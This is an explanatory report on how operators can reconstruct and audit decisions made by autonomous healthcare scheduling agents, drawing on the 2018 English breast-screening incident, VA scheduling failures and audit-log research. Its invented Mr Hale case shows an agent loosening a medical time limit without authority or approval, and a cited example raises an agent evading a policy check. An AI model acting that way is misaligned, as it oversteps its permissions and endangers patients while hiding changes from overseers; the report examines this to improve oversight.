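# How operators can learn why an autonomous scheduling agent acted as it did, and who answers for its failures

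## What does an autonomous scheduling system do, and what must an operator find out when it fails?

An autonomous scheduling system is software that decides who works which shift, which carer visits which client or when a patient sees a doctor, and then enters the decision in the rota or appointment book with little or no human input. Hospitals, GP practices and home-care agencies use these systems. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system at the workplace, such as a care coordinator or ward manager. When a carer misses a visit or a shift stands empty, the operator has to find out how the scheduling decision came about. How hard that is depends a good deal on the kind of software.

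In home care, the scheduling task has a standard form. *Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023) starts from a list of patients to visit on one day, a list of carers with different skills, and one or more time windows in which each patient can receive a carer. Every visit needs a carer with the right skills, and every carer must be back at base before the working day ends. A carer may arrive outside the window, but this adds a penalty to the schedule.

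That makes the time window a soft constraint, which a schedule may break at a stated penalty. A schedule may never break a hard constraint. Somebody has to decide which kind to use, and researchers differ. *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) uses hard windows, even under the worst travel times, because badly timed blood-pressure or diabetes medicines can put a patient in hospital. The same line in a care plan can therefore enter the software as a rule it must follow or as a preference it may break to reduce mileage.

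### Fixed rules, optimisers and agents

The simplest scheduler follows instructions that someone wrote in advance. *Artificial Intelligence for Hospital Scheduling* (Biot, Tabbuso and Marechal, 2026) describes one in the children's department of a Belgian hospital. Doctors enter their absences and wishes in an Excel sheet. A macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, fills the on-call roster, then assigns one senior physician to the emergency department and two to the inpatient unit for each day. It chooses doctors who do only hospital work first, then the others in a set order. If the rules leave a post empty, the macro can colour the cell red or open a warning window, and a person resolves the problem.

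ChatGPT wrote these macros from plain-language instructions, in about 40 hours of work with the person in charge of the rota, who had no programming background. The macro, not ChatGPT, chooses who works on a given day, using the same rules each time. An operator can learn why a doctor got a particular Saturday by following the rules in order until one of them selects her. Biot and colleagues traced most of their errors to ambiguously worded rules or incomplete references to cells in the sheet.

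An optimiser searches possible schedules for one that obeys the hard constraints and has the lowest penalty score, rather than following a fixed order. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a scoping review from 2026, found that optimisation algorithms are commonly used for nurse rostering and shift allocation. The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan, which has 760 nurses, is trying out an optimiser in six of its 19 wards. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program works from about 100 logical rules. The hard ones include the number of working days in each four-week period, usually 20, and the shifts that nurses have asked for or asked to avoid. The soft ones include a fair spread of weekends off and no single working days between rest days. Each ward ranks its soft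 constraints, and the program reduces penalties for the highest-ranked ones first.

Anyone who has to explain a roster from the Yamanashi system needs to know that the program can break its hard constraints, and how it rebuilds a roster after a sudden absence. Wards are often short of staff, and sometimes no roster satisfies every rule, so the designers added a switch that lets the program break hard constraints at a high penalty. They needed it for 60% of the test problems they modelled on the hospital's own. After a sudden absence, the head nurse can fix the shifts that must stay and clear others, and the program rebuilds the roster. It favours existing assignments but doesn't guarantee them, so a nurse may lose a free Sunday because a colleague fell ill. No single rule explains why she got the Sunday shift, because it was part of the best whole roster the program had found when the head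 nurse stopped the search.

Agents add a language model to all this. An agent is software built on such a model that takes actions, such as changing a rota or sending a message, as well as producing text. Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, built a research prototype called CareConnect that books clinic appointments, and its working loop is typical:

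1. A patient writes or speaks. A rule-based filter looks for emergencies and requests for medical advice, and answers those with a fixed reply before the language model receives anything.
2. The model receives the conversation, the date, the patient's identity and descriptions of eight tools, such as one that lists free slots and one that books a slot.
3. The model proposes a tool call. Ordinary code checks it, for instance that the slot belongs to the doctor named in the call, and then runs it against the appointment database.
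4. The result goes back into the conversation and the model proposes its next step, for at most ten rounds, until it writes a reply to the patient.

CareConnect, which books one appointment at a time, completed 91.8% of 680 synthetic test scenarios. A rota for a whole team is much harder to get right. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gave 13 language models 1,132 scheduling problems in words, without other software to help. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied every hard constraint in 55.9% of the problems. Nearly all the models succeeded nearly all the time on the easy nurse rosters from one competition, but GPT-5.5 produced no valid rosters for the 18 difficult ones from the same competition. Listing the same constraints in a different order changed how many of them some models broke.

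Newer models have since replaced those, but a test from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 15 nurse-rostering problems. When the model wrote the roster itself, it never reached the best solution, and in 13 cases it broke a hard constraint or produced no roster. When it wrote the problem as code for an optimiser, it reached the best solution in nine cases and missed it by one or two penalty points in the other six.

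Designers therefore avoid having the language model solve the problem itself. *StaffPro* (2025), an agent for staffing projects, leaves the constraints to a separate scheduling algorithm and uses the language model only for tasks that no better method can handle. *COOPA* (2026), a system for planning problems in general, gives the component that assigns work a standing instruction, "Do not try to solve the problem directly." A scheduling agent of this type reads the messages, turns them into constraints, calls an optimiser and writes the result into the rota.

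This arrangement moves the weak point to the translation. An optimiser solves whatever problem it receives, so a mistranslated request can produce a wrong schedule even when every later step runs correctly. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn descriptions of staffing problems into mathematical models in several stages. The modelling errors came consistently from one early stage, which extracts the facts from the text. For example, GPT-4o failed to identify which shifts included a Saturday or a Sunday. The best method that Goel and colleagues tested still got about one in nine of their 355 problems wrong. In one of those, it gave top priority to the wishes that the request had said to give up first.

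### Where agents schedule in care

As of late 2026, most public information about AI agents in health care comes from the companies that sell them. Phone calls are the busiest area. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced on 17 November 2026 that its Connect Health agents can now handle patients' incoming calls on their own, including bookings. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports AWS's figure that the product cut about a minute from an average four-minute call at UC San Diego Health. Staff had spent that time checking callers' identities, a much narrower job than booking. AWS also says that urgent calls, frustrated callers and anyone who asks for a person go to staff.

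British GP practices use similar products that differ in autonomy. *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices* (Telecompaper) describes an agent that answers the phone, asks triage questions and enters the answers for staff to review. An AI receptionist called Emma takes calls at several practices in South Yorkshire, where the patient watchdog Healthwatch Rotherham has heard complaints that it cannot understand a broad local accent. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one patient who hung up and did not bother to book. Such a failure is easy to miss because it leaves no wrong entry in the appointment book.

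Patients have begun to use their own AI agents to schedule appointments. In October 2026, the booking site Zocdoc opened its platform to these agents, provided that each one registers and gets the patient's consent before it books or cancels. The company says agent traffic has grown nearly 30-fold since July (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, thinks health systems must either block such agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

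*AI agents in home care*, from the software company AlayaCare, advertises an agent for home visits and shift cover that spots a carer's time off, matches the open visits with qualified carers and contacts them. If a carer accepts, the schedule updates; if nobody does, the agent passes the problem to staff. AlayaCare promises that every action is "logged and human-approved", but it also promises updates "without manual follow-up" and more autonomy as the agents prove themselves, so it is unclear what a human approves, or when. Sona, which sells rota software to social-care providers, is more specific about the human's role. According to Maria (2025), in *Revolutionising Social Care with the world's first Agentic WFM for the frontline*, Sona's scheduling agent proposes a few high-impact changes to the rota and a manager applies them "with one click". Neither company gives an error rate for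 the changes its agent makes or proposes.

### An invented case: Mr Hale's insulin visit

In this invented example, a home-care agency uses an agent together with an optimiser. One of the agency's clients, Mr Hale, needs a morning visit for his insulin, and his care plan requires the visit to start by 08:30.

- **06:10.** Ana, a carer on that morning's rota, reports sick.
- **06:13.** The agent prepares the day's visits for rescheduling. It re-enters Mr Hale's visit as "morning, start by 11:00".
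- **06:14.** The optimiser returns a new rota.
- **06:20.** The care coordinator approves 14 changes with one click. The screen shows the new times but not the old limits.
- **10:30.** Ben, the replacement carer, arrives and finds Mr Hale unwell.

Ben's visit is two hours later than the care plan allows but half an hour before the limit the optimiser received, so anyone who checks it against the optimiser's own constraints will find nothing wrong with its timing. The 06:13 entry, like GPT-4o's trouble with weekends, is an error in transferring a fact from text into the optimiser's input. The approval screen works much like the one-click approval that Sona describes.

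### Four questions after a failure

The coordinator now has to find out what happened, why the system did this rather than something else, whether it was allowed to, and who must answer for it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers three of these questions, using the example of an office agent that has emailed customer information to the wrong person. It omits the second question, which can hardly be left out in scheduling because an early visit for one client occupies a carer whom another client may also need at that hour.

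An operator can find out what happened from the trace, the time-ordered record of what an agent read, decided, called and changed in one run. If the coordinator has only the finished rota, she sees that Ben was due late and will probably attribute it to Ana's illness. A trace that includes the 06:13 entry, with both the old limit and the new one, points to the changed limit instead.

Even a complete trace may show that 08:30 became 11:00 without showing why. The coordinator needs to know why Ben came at 10:30 and not by 08:30, which is a contrastive question. The optimiser's limits and penalties explain its part, since a 10:30 visit broke no limit it had. An explanation of the agent's part has to account for the 11:00 limit. If asked, the agent will very likely give a plausible reason, but the reason may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what produced the entry. The coordinator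 also needs a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one input or step been different. Here, that means finding out whether anyone could have reached Mr Hale in time if the limit had stayed at 08:30. If no carer was free, correcting the entry would not have saved the visit, and the agency has a staffing problem as well as a software problem.

The visit clearly broke the care plan, but it is harder to establish whether the system was allowed to do this. Whether the agent had authority to alter a medical time limit depends on what the agency had told it to treat as changeable, and on whether anyone had written that down. At 06:20 the coordinator approved a list of new times, but the screen did not show the new limit, so it is doubtful that this approval covered it.

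The last question concerns accountability. A system is accountable when someone can determine whether it complied with the rules and an identifiable person or body must answer for the outcome. Nian and colleagues distinguish this from auditability, which means leaving enough trustworthy evidence for others to reconstruct and judge the system's behaviour later. They argue that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". That seems right, but evidence alone does not settle who must answer. Even with a perfect trace of Mr Hale's morning, the agency could blame the software company, the company could blame the way the agency set up the agent, and both could blame the coordinator.

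Nian and colleagues also allow the answer to be a component anywhere on the chain from the user through the agent to its tools and outside services. That answer can help an engineer repair the system, but Mr Hale's family needs a person or an organisation, which could be the provider that supplied the system, the deployer that used it in its work, or a member of staff. Nurses and nurse leaders in *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* agreed that ultimate responsibility for a schedule must remain with human planners. Here that planner is the coordinator, who had to approve 14 changes on a screen that did not show the old limits.

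## Why did two health services struggle to explain their own scheduling failures?

The altered time limit in Mr Hale's case is invented, but health services have had to investigate similar failures in older scheduling software. In England in 2018, officials blamed a computer algorithm for missed breast-screening invitations, although most of the trouble came from a policy document that did not match the software. In Columbus, Ohio, in 2022, new software failed to prompt staff to rebook a patient who had missed a mental-health appointment, and the patient's record showed only that the staff had stopped calling. Both systems followed fixed rules that a programmer could read, which should have made them easier to explain than an AI agent, yet in each case it took months to establish what had gone wrong.

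### The missing breast-screening invitations

On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women in England had not received their final invitation to breast screening since 2009. His advisers had attributed this to "a problem with a computer algorithm". Seven months later Lynda Thomas and Martin Gore, who chaired the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), concluded that the software had broadly worked as its designers intended. They thought about 5,000 women had not received an invitation they should have.

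The way the programme chooses whom to invite helps explain how the two figures could be so far apart. In most areas, the specialist screening equipment travels in a mobile unit that returns to each site every three years. When a visit is due, the local screening unit draws up a batch, usually the women of the right age at one GP practice. The software picks them by year of birth, not by birthday. Depending on when the equipment comes round, a woman gets her first invitation in the year she turns 50, 51 or 52, and another every three years after that. Her seventh and last comes in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70. Some women are still 67 when it arrives because their birthday falls later in the year.

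Most units had worked this way since the late 1980s, but the reviewers could find no document that specified whether screening up to the age of 70 meant up to a woman's 70th birthday or up to the day before her 71st. In 2013 the government split responsibility for the programme between the Department of Health, NHS England and a new agency, Public Health England, and officials wrote a national specification for the service. A new sentence in the November 2013 version required units to invite women again "within 36 months of their previous screening" until they turned 71.

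Suppose a woman was born in October 1945 and her GP practice came up for screening in spring 2013. She was 67 but would turn 68 that year, so under the software's rule this was her last invitation. When the equipment came back in spring 2016, she was 70, and the specification entitled her to another invitation. But she counted as 71 by year of birth, which put her out of range.

There is no complete record of why officials added the sentence, and none of the three organisations could tell the reviewers how it was approved. Thomas and Gore believe it was a mistake. Nobody changed the software to match it or told the screening units about a new policy. The units kept sending letters saying that women who would be 70 or over in three years would not automatically hear from them again.

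### Why officials suspected a clinical trial

By 2018 about five in six screening units were taking part in AgeX, a trial led by Oxford University researchers to find out whether screening helps women slightly younger or older than the usual range. Staff requested a wider batch, of women turning 47 to 73 that year. Extra code in the invitation software then chose at random whether to keep the extra younger women or the extra older ones, and removed the other group from the batch.

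This code also used year of birth, so in the spring of 2016 it would have treated the woman born in October 1945 as one of the extra older women, although she was still 70. If her batch drew the younger group, she received no invitation and the data showed that the trial had removed her. Without the trial she would not have been in the batch, but an official who took the specification as the rule would naturally conclude that the trial had deprived her of an invitation.

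Public Health England's *Internal PHE investation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) gives another reason why the trial appeared to be at fault. In October 2017 the agency had told units to make better use of "failsafe" reports, which list women who are about to go more than three years without an invitation. It wanted the reports to catch every woman up to her 71st birthday. But the trial code suspended women for three years if they had not been selected in the draw, which stopped the failsafe from inviting them.

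The trial code also had a small but real fault. To find the oldest women eligible for routine screening, it subtracted 70 from the year of a date that staff had typed in for the batch. Where screening ran from December 2015 into January 2016, a December date gave 1945 as the earliest year of birth and a January date gave 1946. If staff typed the January date, a woman born in mid-December 1945 fell into the trial group and could lose her invitation at the age of 69, although every version of the policy entitled her to one. The company that then maintained the software had queried this use of the date in 2009. The official in charge of the software confirmed by email that it should stay, although units already differed in how they filled in the date. The decision behind the sentence of November 2013 left no such record.

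Staff at the City, Sandwell and Walsall screening unit had found the right explanation well before the minister spoke. In March 2017 they noticed that the software ignored the month of birth and was removing some women before they turned 71. They asked Hitachi, which by then maintained the software, to make it use the full date. Hitachi looked into it and replied, correctly, that the software was following the year-of-birth rule it had been set up with. Someone other than Hitachi needed to ask whether that rule still matched what the programme had promised women, but it seems that nobody did.

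Public Health England declared a national incident in January 2018. The trial team told the agency that the algorithm matched the way the programme had always run, and one of the agency's own quality-assurance leads traced the exclusions to the old decision to use year of birth. The agency still kept to the specification, on internal legal advice. According to the Independent Breast Screening Review, the lawyers had not been given all the facts about how units worked in practice.

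### Three systems and no single owner

Three computer systems produced each invitation, and different organisations looked after them.

| System | What it did | Who ran or maintained it | Who was responsible for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Breast Screening Services system (NBSS) | Held each unit's clinical records, made the appointments and ran the trial code | Hitachi | Public Health England |
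| Breast Screening Select (BS-Select), added in 2016 | Drew up the batch of women to invite | NHS Digital, the health service's IT body | Public Health England |
| National Health Application and Infrastructure Services (NHAIS) | Supplied names, addresses and GP registrations | Capita, with technical support from NHS Digital | NHS England |

NBSS existed as 78 separate local copies and NHAIS as 82 separate databases, so until BS-Select arrived, nobody could see nationally how old women were when units invited them. The national performance measure did not help, because it referred to women aged "53 to 70" without defining 70 either.

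Staff had to enter the details of each batch twice, first into NBSS and then into BS-Select. Only the second entry determined which women the batch contained, and the reviewers thought this might not be obvious to staff. They concluded that data-entry errors probably explain many of the 5,000 invitations that really did go missing over nine years. Other women had moved to a practice that had just had its turn, and could wait up to five years unless the failsafe report identified them. Late-running units were another cause, since at least a fifth of units were behind the three-year schedule at any one time and a woman could pass the upper age limit before her turn came.

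The evidence for why these 5,000 women's invitations were missing is fairly weak. The reviewers blamed mistakes in using the systems because they had ruled out other causes, not because they had traced each missing invitation to a particular entry. They are also not quite consistent, since they list a mismatch with an algorithm as another cause in their introduction but rule out any systemic IT error in a later chapter.

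Later checks showed that the larger figures were unreliable. An early estimate of 206,000 women rested on data from about 30% of screening centres. Hunt's 450,000 was the highest possible number and included women who had moved away or died. Officials then wrote to about 196,000 women, but later found that 74,000 of them should not have been on the list, which left about 122,000. All but 5,000 of these had received their last invitation in the year they turned 68, as the software's designers intended. The reviewers argued that about 55,000 of this group could not have missed a screening under the specification, because their next one would have been due before it was written. By their count, officials had wrongly told 129,000 women, about two-thirds of those they contacted, that they might have missed a screening.

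There is still no agreed figure for the rest. Public Health England's own investigation, published on the same day, still describes a failure to offer more than 120,000 women their final screening. The two bodies agree on how the software chose women and where it departed from the specification, but they disagree about which rule the programme was supposed to follow. More data about the software cannot settle that disagreement.

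Nobody was responsible for settling the question. The Independent Breast Screening Review found that the programme had "no senior responsible owner", meaning that no single person had to make sure its parts worked together. The Department of Health set policy, NHS England paid for the service and held the contracts, and Public Health England drafted the specifications, provided some of the software and checked quality. They had plenty of meetings for reporting to one another, but NHS Digital, which held the data, did not join the group handling the incident until the group's second meeting, in mid-April 2018, three months after the incident began.

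The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019) confirmed that the upper age limit would remain 70 years and 364 days while an expert committee considered the question. The government set about changing the software to match. It also moved the official start of the incident from 2009 to 1 April 2014, when the specification was due to take effect. By the government's account, the woman born in October 1945 therefore did miss an invitation, though Thomas and Gore consider it debatable whether she was ever owed one.

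### The missed appointment in Columbus

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health service for military veterans. In 2018 it hired Cerner to replace its electronic health record system. The VA's health centre in Columbus was the first site to use the new scheduling software. In the spring of 2022, a patient with a history of depression, drug use and suicide attempts contacted the centre again after about a year without treatment. The timeline below comes from the VA Office of Inspector General's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024). Day 1 is the day of the patient's first telephone appointment.

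- **Day 3.** The patient sees a psychologist, who plans a follow-up in two weeks.
- **Day 14.** The patient misses the follow-up. The psychologist and a scheduling assistant each leave a voicemail. The assistant also posts a letter and marks the appointment as a no-show.
- **Day 16.** The patient misses a primary-care appointment.
- **Day 45.** An assistant phones and writes again, following the missed primary-care appointment.
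- **Day 56.** The patient dies of an accidental overdose.
- **Day 64.** An administrator files a fault ticket because no-shows and cancellations are not reaching the rescheduling queue.
- **Day 121.** The centre's managers receive a list of the patients affected and begin to review their care.
- **Day 135.** The supplier, by now part of Oracle, records the fault as resolved.
- **Day 136.** The centre records the patient's death, after word from a funeral home.
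- **Day 158.** Managers tell a relative about the scheduling error and apologise.

VA rules required four attempts to rebook a missed mental-health appointment: three phone calls on separate days and a letter. Once someone marked an appointment as a no-show, the software should have added the patient's details to a queue that prompted schedulers to keep trying. The assistant marked the appointment correctly, but the details never reached the queue.

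Staff had made two calls on the same day and sent one letter. They were at least one call short and had done nothing on two of the three days they should have used. Someone who read only the patient's record would think staff had given up after an afternoon. The record listed the no-show and the calls, but did not show that a prompt should have followed and hadn't. Schedulers working through the queue could not tell that a patient was missing from it.

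The inspectors confirmed that the software error led to the missing calls, but wrote only that the lack of contact "may have contributed" to the patient's withdrawal from treatment and ultimately to the relapse and death. The title of their report makes a stronger claim, that the error and inadequate care "Contributed to a Patient Death". The wording in the text fits the evidence better, because another voicemail might have gone unanswered too. In 2021 staff had spent months trying to reach the same patient by phone, by post and once by a home visit, mostly without success.

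The inspectors also criticised the patient's clinical care. The nurse practitioner who spoke to the patient on day 1 did not take a full psychiatric history or find out why the patient wanted to restart medication. The psychologist, who was not yet licensed, did not thoroughly assess the patient's severe depression, and the psychologist's supervisor did not notice. The centre's head of behavioural health had reviewed the same care and thought the staff had done everything policy required. This care came before the missed appointment, so even a perfect record of the software fault would explain only part of what went wrong.

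Soon after the missed appointment, the VA relaxed the rule. From late May 2022, staff at sites with the new software had to make only two attempts to contact a patient. The official responsible told the inspectors that the software did not readily track attempts for each appointment, and that the lower number was meant to "make this workable". The official's team had not discussed the change with the VA's mental-health leaders. A revised version that September allowed staff to send a letter on the same day as the first attempt. What the Columbus staff did on day 14 would apparently have been enough under that version. An investigator who looked up the procedure a few months later without checking its date could have found no breach.

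The English government changed its software to match a rule that may have been a mistake, while the VA relaxed a rule to suit its software. To explain a failure at either service, an investigator has to know which version of the software or rule applied on the day it happened.

### How do you notice something that never happened?

The VA had already had a larger problem of this kind. At its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, the same new software lost more than 11,000 orders for scans, follow-up appointments and other care between October 2020 and June 2021. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), clinicians placing an order had to choose a location from a menu that included locations that did not match the order. If a clinician chose one of those, the software accepted the order without alerting the clinician, but instead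 of delivering it, sent it to a holding list, the "unknown queue", which staff at the centre could not see.

The inspectors treat this as a different fault from the one in Columbus, but its effect was similar. Staff had done their part and saw nothing wrong on the screen, but the next step never happened. The first fault ticket came four days after the system went live, from a radiology technician whose patients had asked about scans that nobody had booked. By the next day, the supplier's staff had found more than 2,000 lost orders. VA clinicians later identified 149 cases of harm, two of them major. In one case they classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment with a pharmacist.

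The VA's deputy secretary argued that unfulfilled orders were mainly due to human error, such as data entry mistakes. The inspectors rejected this, pointing out that the VA's old system warned clinicians about an invalid order and would not let anyone sign it. Clinicians will sometimes pick the wrong menu item in any system, but in the new one they could make that mistake and go on believing that the patient had an appointment.

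VA staff rated the unknown queue as "very difficult" to detect. A log records only what happened, so it has no entry for a call that nobody made. To find such an omission, someone has to state in advance what should happen and by when, then compare that with the log. In Spokane, patients noticed the omissions because they knew they were waiting for a scan. A patient who has drifted away from treatment, as in Columbus, is unlikely to call to ask why nobody has been in touch.

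Omissions like this can happen without faulty software. The VA also requires staff to send cards or letters at least monthly for a year to patients removed from its list of those at high risk of suicide. The Columbus patient came off the list in 2021, but the coordinator who emailed that month's names to a colleague left this one out, so no letters were sent. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, a manager discovered the omission while preparing for an interview with the inspectors in February 2023, many months after the patient's death. Since May 2022 the team has used a dashboard that lists every such patient for 12 months, and each month staff check that everyone on it is getting letters. This is much safer because staff start from the people who should get letters and don't depend on anyone remembering to send an email.

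The same idea would have exposed the fault in the rescheduling queue. Each evening, a program could have compared the day's no-shows with the new entries in the queue. It would have found a mismatch by day 14 at the latest, six weeks before the patient died and 50 days before the fault ticket. A second check could have looked for patients who had missed an appointment and not had three calls within, say, a week. This would also catch cases where the queue works but staff are too busy to act on it. Nobody can know whether either check would have saved this patient, but the centre's managers would at least have learned much sooner that they had a software problem and which patients it affected. VA staff later had to review 21,658 appointments.

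After the inspectors recommended permanent monitoring, the VA promised to check, for each new type of appointment, the setting that sends no-shows to the queue. This check should catch a wrong setting, but a queue can fail for other reasons, and a correct setting does not show that anybody called the patient. The English response looks stronger on this point. The Department of Health and Social Care describes a monthly check of 35 indicators, including the ages at which units actually invite women, and a national panel that passes exceptions on for action.

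Monitoring also strains staff. A manager at one of the VA's sites described staff burning out from "a constant state of hypervigilance" as they checked and re-entered orders from the unknown queue. In June 2022, the official in charge of the new software told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

England already had an alert for missing invitations, called the failsafe report. Each unit chose when to run it and which ages to include. A report that stops at 70 by year of birth leaves out women who are still entitled to an invitation because they have not yet turned 71, however often it is run. Staff would see an empty list and conclude that nobody had been missed. An alert of this kind can only find departures from the rule it contains, so it cannot reveal that the rule itself is wrong or out of date.

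Officials in England lacked a record of the rule in force. If each batch had carried a note of the birth years it covered, the policy those years came from and the effect of the trial's draw, an official in January 2018 could have looked up the woman born in October 1945. The official would have seen that her routine invitations ended in 2013, under a rule based on year of birth, and that the trial had later considered her for an extra one, so it had taken nothing away from her. The note would not have shown whether the year-of-birth rule was still the right one. To judge that, officials also needed a record of who added the sentence to the specification, why they added it, and whether anyone had asked for the software to change. They could then have spent the spring of 2018 deciding whether they had meant to raise the age limit, instead of looking for a fault in the trial.

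In Columbus, a dated copy of the rule would have shown that staff owed the patient three calls and a letter on day 14, but not why they stopped. To explain that, an investigator also needed a record showing that the software should have created a queue entry and didn't. Without the dated rule, people can blame software for confusion over policy, as they did in England, and without a record of the missing entry, they can blame staff for a software fault.

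Mr Hale's home-care agency would need both. Suppose it had set up an alert for late insulin visits, and the alert took its deadline from the rota system, where the agent had entered 11:00. Ben arrived at 10:30, so the alert would never have gone off. If the alert had taken its deadline from the care plan, it would have gone off at 08:30, two hours before anyone reached Mr Hale. An alert meant to catch an agent's mistakes has to take its deadlines from a source the agent cannot change.

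## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

The patient's record in Columbus listed the calls staff had made, but not the prompt the software had failed to give them. To avoid gaps like this, someone has to decide what the log will record before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an investigator wants to reach, which has five parts: the action, the circumstances, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence resists tampering. Each part depends on a different condition, and a log can meet four conditions and still fail the fifth.

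### Five conditions and how to measure them

| Condition | What the investigator needs to know | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Coverage: relevant actions in the log ÷ all relevant actions. Fidelity: needed details present ÷ details needed, averaged over the logged actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances, including retries, approvals and handovers | Phases visible in the log ÷ phases that took place |
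| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with the rules | Rules the log can settle ÷ all the rules to be checked |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was behind the action | Actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them ÷ all relevant actions |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the log unnoticed | A level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) |

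Relevant actions are those that matter to some rule, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and tasks passed to another agent. The first condition needs two measures because a log can include every action without describing any of them usefully. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that were logged, and fidelity is the share of needed details that were recorded. Suppose the agent took six relevant actions over Mr Hale's visit, and an investigator needs nine details about each. Five entries are complete, but the 06:13 entry has only the time and the name of the tool. Coverage is 100% and fidelity is 87%, but nobody can tell from the log that the time of the visit was changed from 08:30 to 11:00.

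Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every measure reaches a threshold that the deployer chooses. They give no guidance on choosing it, and a threshold of 85% would pass this log. An average seems the wrong test for an action that changes a medical time limit. The agency should require every detail to be logged for such actions, however good the rest of the log is.

Lifecycle coverage matters because the same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before. Nian and colleagues return to their office agent that emailed out customer information. Its log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved the rewritten one. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job or evaded the check. The share of phases covered can mislead, since a log that covers nine phases out of ten may be missing one step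 or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore also count the steps or minutes in the missing phases.

Both coverage measures are hard to calculate because they divide by everything that happened, including anything missing from the log, so the log alone cannot supply that number. A home-care agency could estimate it by comparing the agent's log with the rota database's change history. Missing phases are harder, because a gap may mean that no approval took place or that the software did not record one. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as unsolved.

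Responsibility can't be attributed correctly if the log doesn't trace a decision back far enough. A log might correctly name the optimiser as the source of Ben's 10:30 visit but omit the agent that gave the optimiser the 11:00 limit. An investigator would then look for a fault in the optimiser, even though it had correctly applied the limit it was given.

### Why one missing field can make a rule undecidable

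Suppose the agency has a rule that only a nurse may loosen a time limit set for medical reasons. To check whether the agent broke it, an investigator needs four fields: the old limit, the new limit, whether the limit was medical, and who authorised the change. The investigator may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell.

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is decidable only if the relevant log entries together supply every field it needs. If the log has no field for the person who authorised a change, any rule that depends on that field is undecidable. An agency could store a million entries without that field and still be unable to check the nurse rule for any of them. If five of its 20 rules depend on the missing field, it can check at most 15.

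The paper says this "is not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful in practice because a designer who leaves out a column may not realise that a whole group of rules can no longer be checked. However, the result is slightly too strict about which fields a rule needs. If the agent had moved Mr Hale's limit from 08:30 to 08:00, tightening it, the investigator could clear the agent without knowing who authorised the change. The missing name matters when the agent loosens a limit, which is when someone is likely to investigate.

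The proposition covers only rules that a computer can check from recorded fields. If a rule requires visits to be early enough to be safe, a clinician must still judge whether they were, even when the log is complete.

### A log entry for 06:13

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a reusable design for an agent's audit trail. The design is meant to record what the agent did and why, and to link each action to the request that prompted it. The sample code records much less. Before each action, it stores the time, a session number, the function's name and a marker that the action is about to start. Yu may have shortened the code for publication, but a programmer who copied it would get entries like the useless 06:13 one described above.

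A fuller entry for the same action might look like this. All its details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run | 06:13:22, run 212, started by Ana's sickness message | What set off the change, and which later steps belong with it |
| Actor and action | Rota agent changed the latest start of Mr Hale's visit | What happened, and which part of the system did it |
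| Source text read | Care plan, version 7: "Insulin. Visit to start by 08:30." | Whether the agent had the correct limit |
| Old and new values | 08:30, 11:00 | Whether the agent loosened the limit, and by how much |
| Rule cited | Rota guide, version 3: "Morning visits start by 11:00." | Where 11:00 may have come from, and whether that rule was in force |
| Software versions | Agent 2.4, instructions 12, plus the versions of the language model and optimiser | Whether other clients faced the same fault |
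| Authority used | Permission to edit visits, granted by the operations manager; medical limits not mentioned | Whether the agent was allowed to make the change |
| Alternatives rejected | None | Whether the agent considered keeping 08:30 or asking the coordinator |
| Approval | Not requested | Whether anyone had accepted the new limit |

The last two fields contain "None" and "Not requested" because a blank could also mean that the software had failed to record something. Ordinary code, not the language model, should copy the source text and the old value into the entry, because a model that misread the care plan could repeat the mistake in the log. The rule cited, however, comes from the model and may not be what produced the 11:00 limit.

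The coordinator's approval at 06:20 needs its own entry, linked to this one by the run number. It should include the fact that her screen displayed 14 new visit times and no limits. If the entry contained only "approved", an investigator would probably conclude that she had accepted the change to 11:00.

A complete entry helps an investigator only if the agent cannot act without writing one. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that the software refuse to save any lasting change until an entry records the evidence for the change, the tests applied, anything still missing and a verdict. In the paper's example, a flood-rescue system predicts that a plan will succeed, but the supporting evidence is weak. The system holds the plan, asks for a drone observation and adds a revised entry without erasing the first.

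At Mr Hale's agency, a similar check could have held any change that loosened a medical limit without approval. Chang and Chang have not tested their design in a working system, and they present the flood case only as an illustration. Their rule would not have helped in Columbus, because the software there made no changes.

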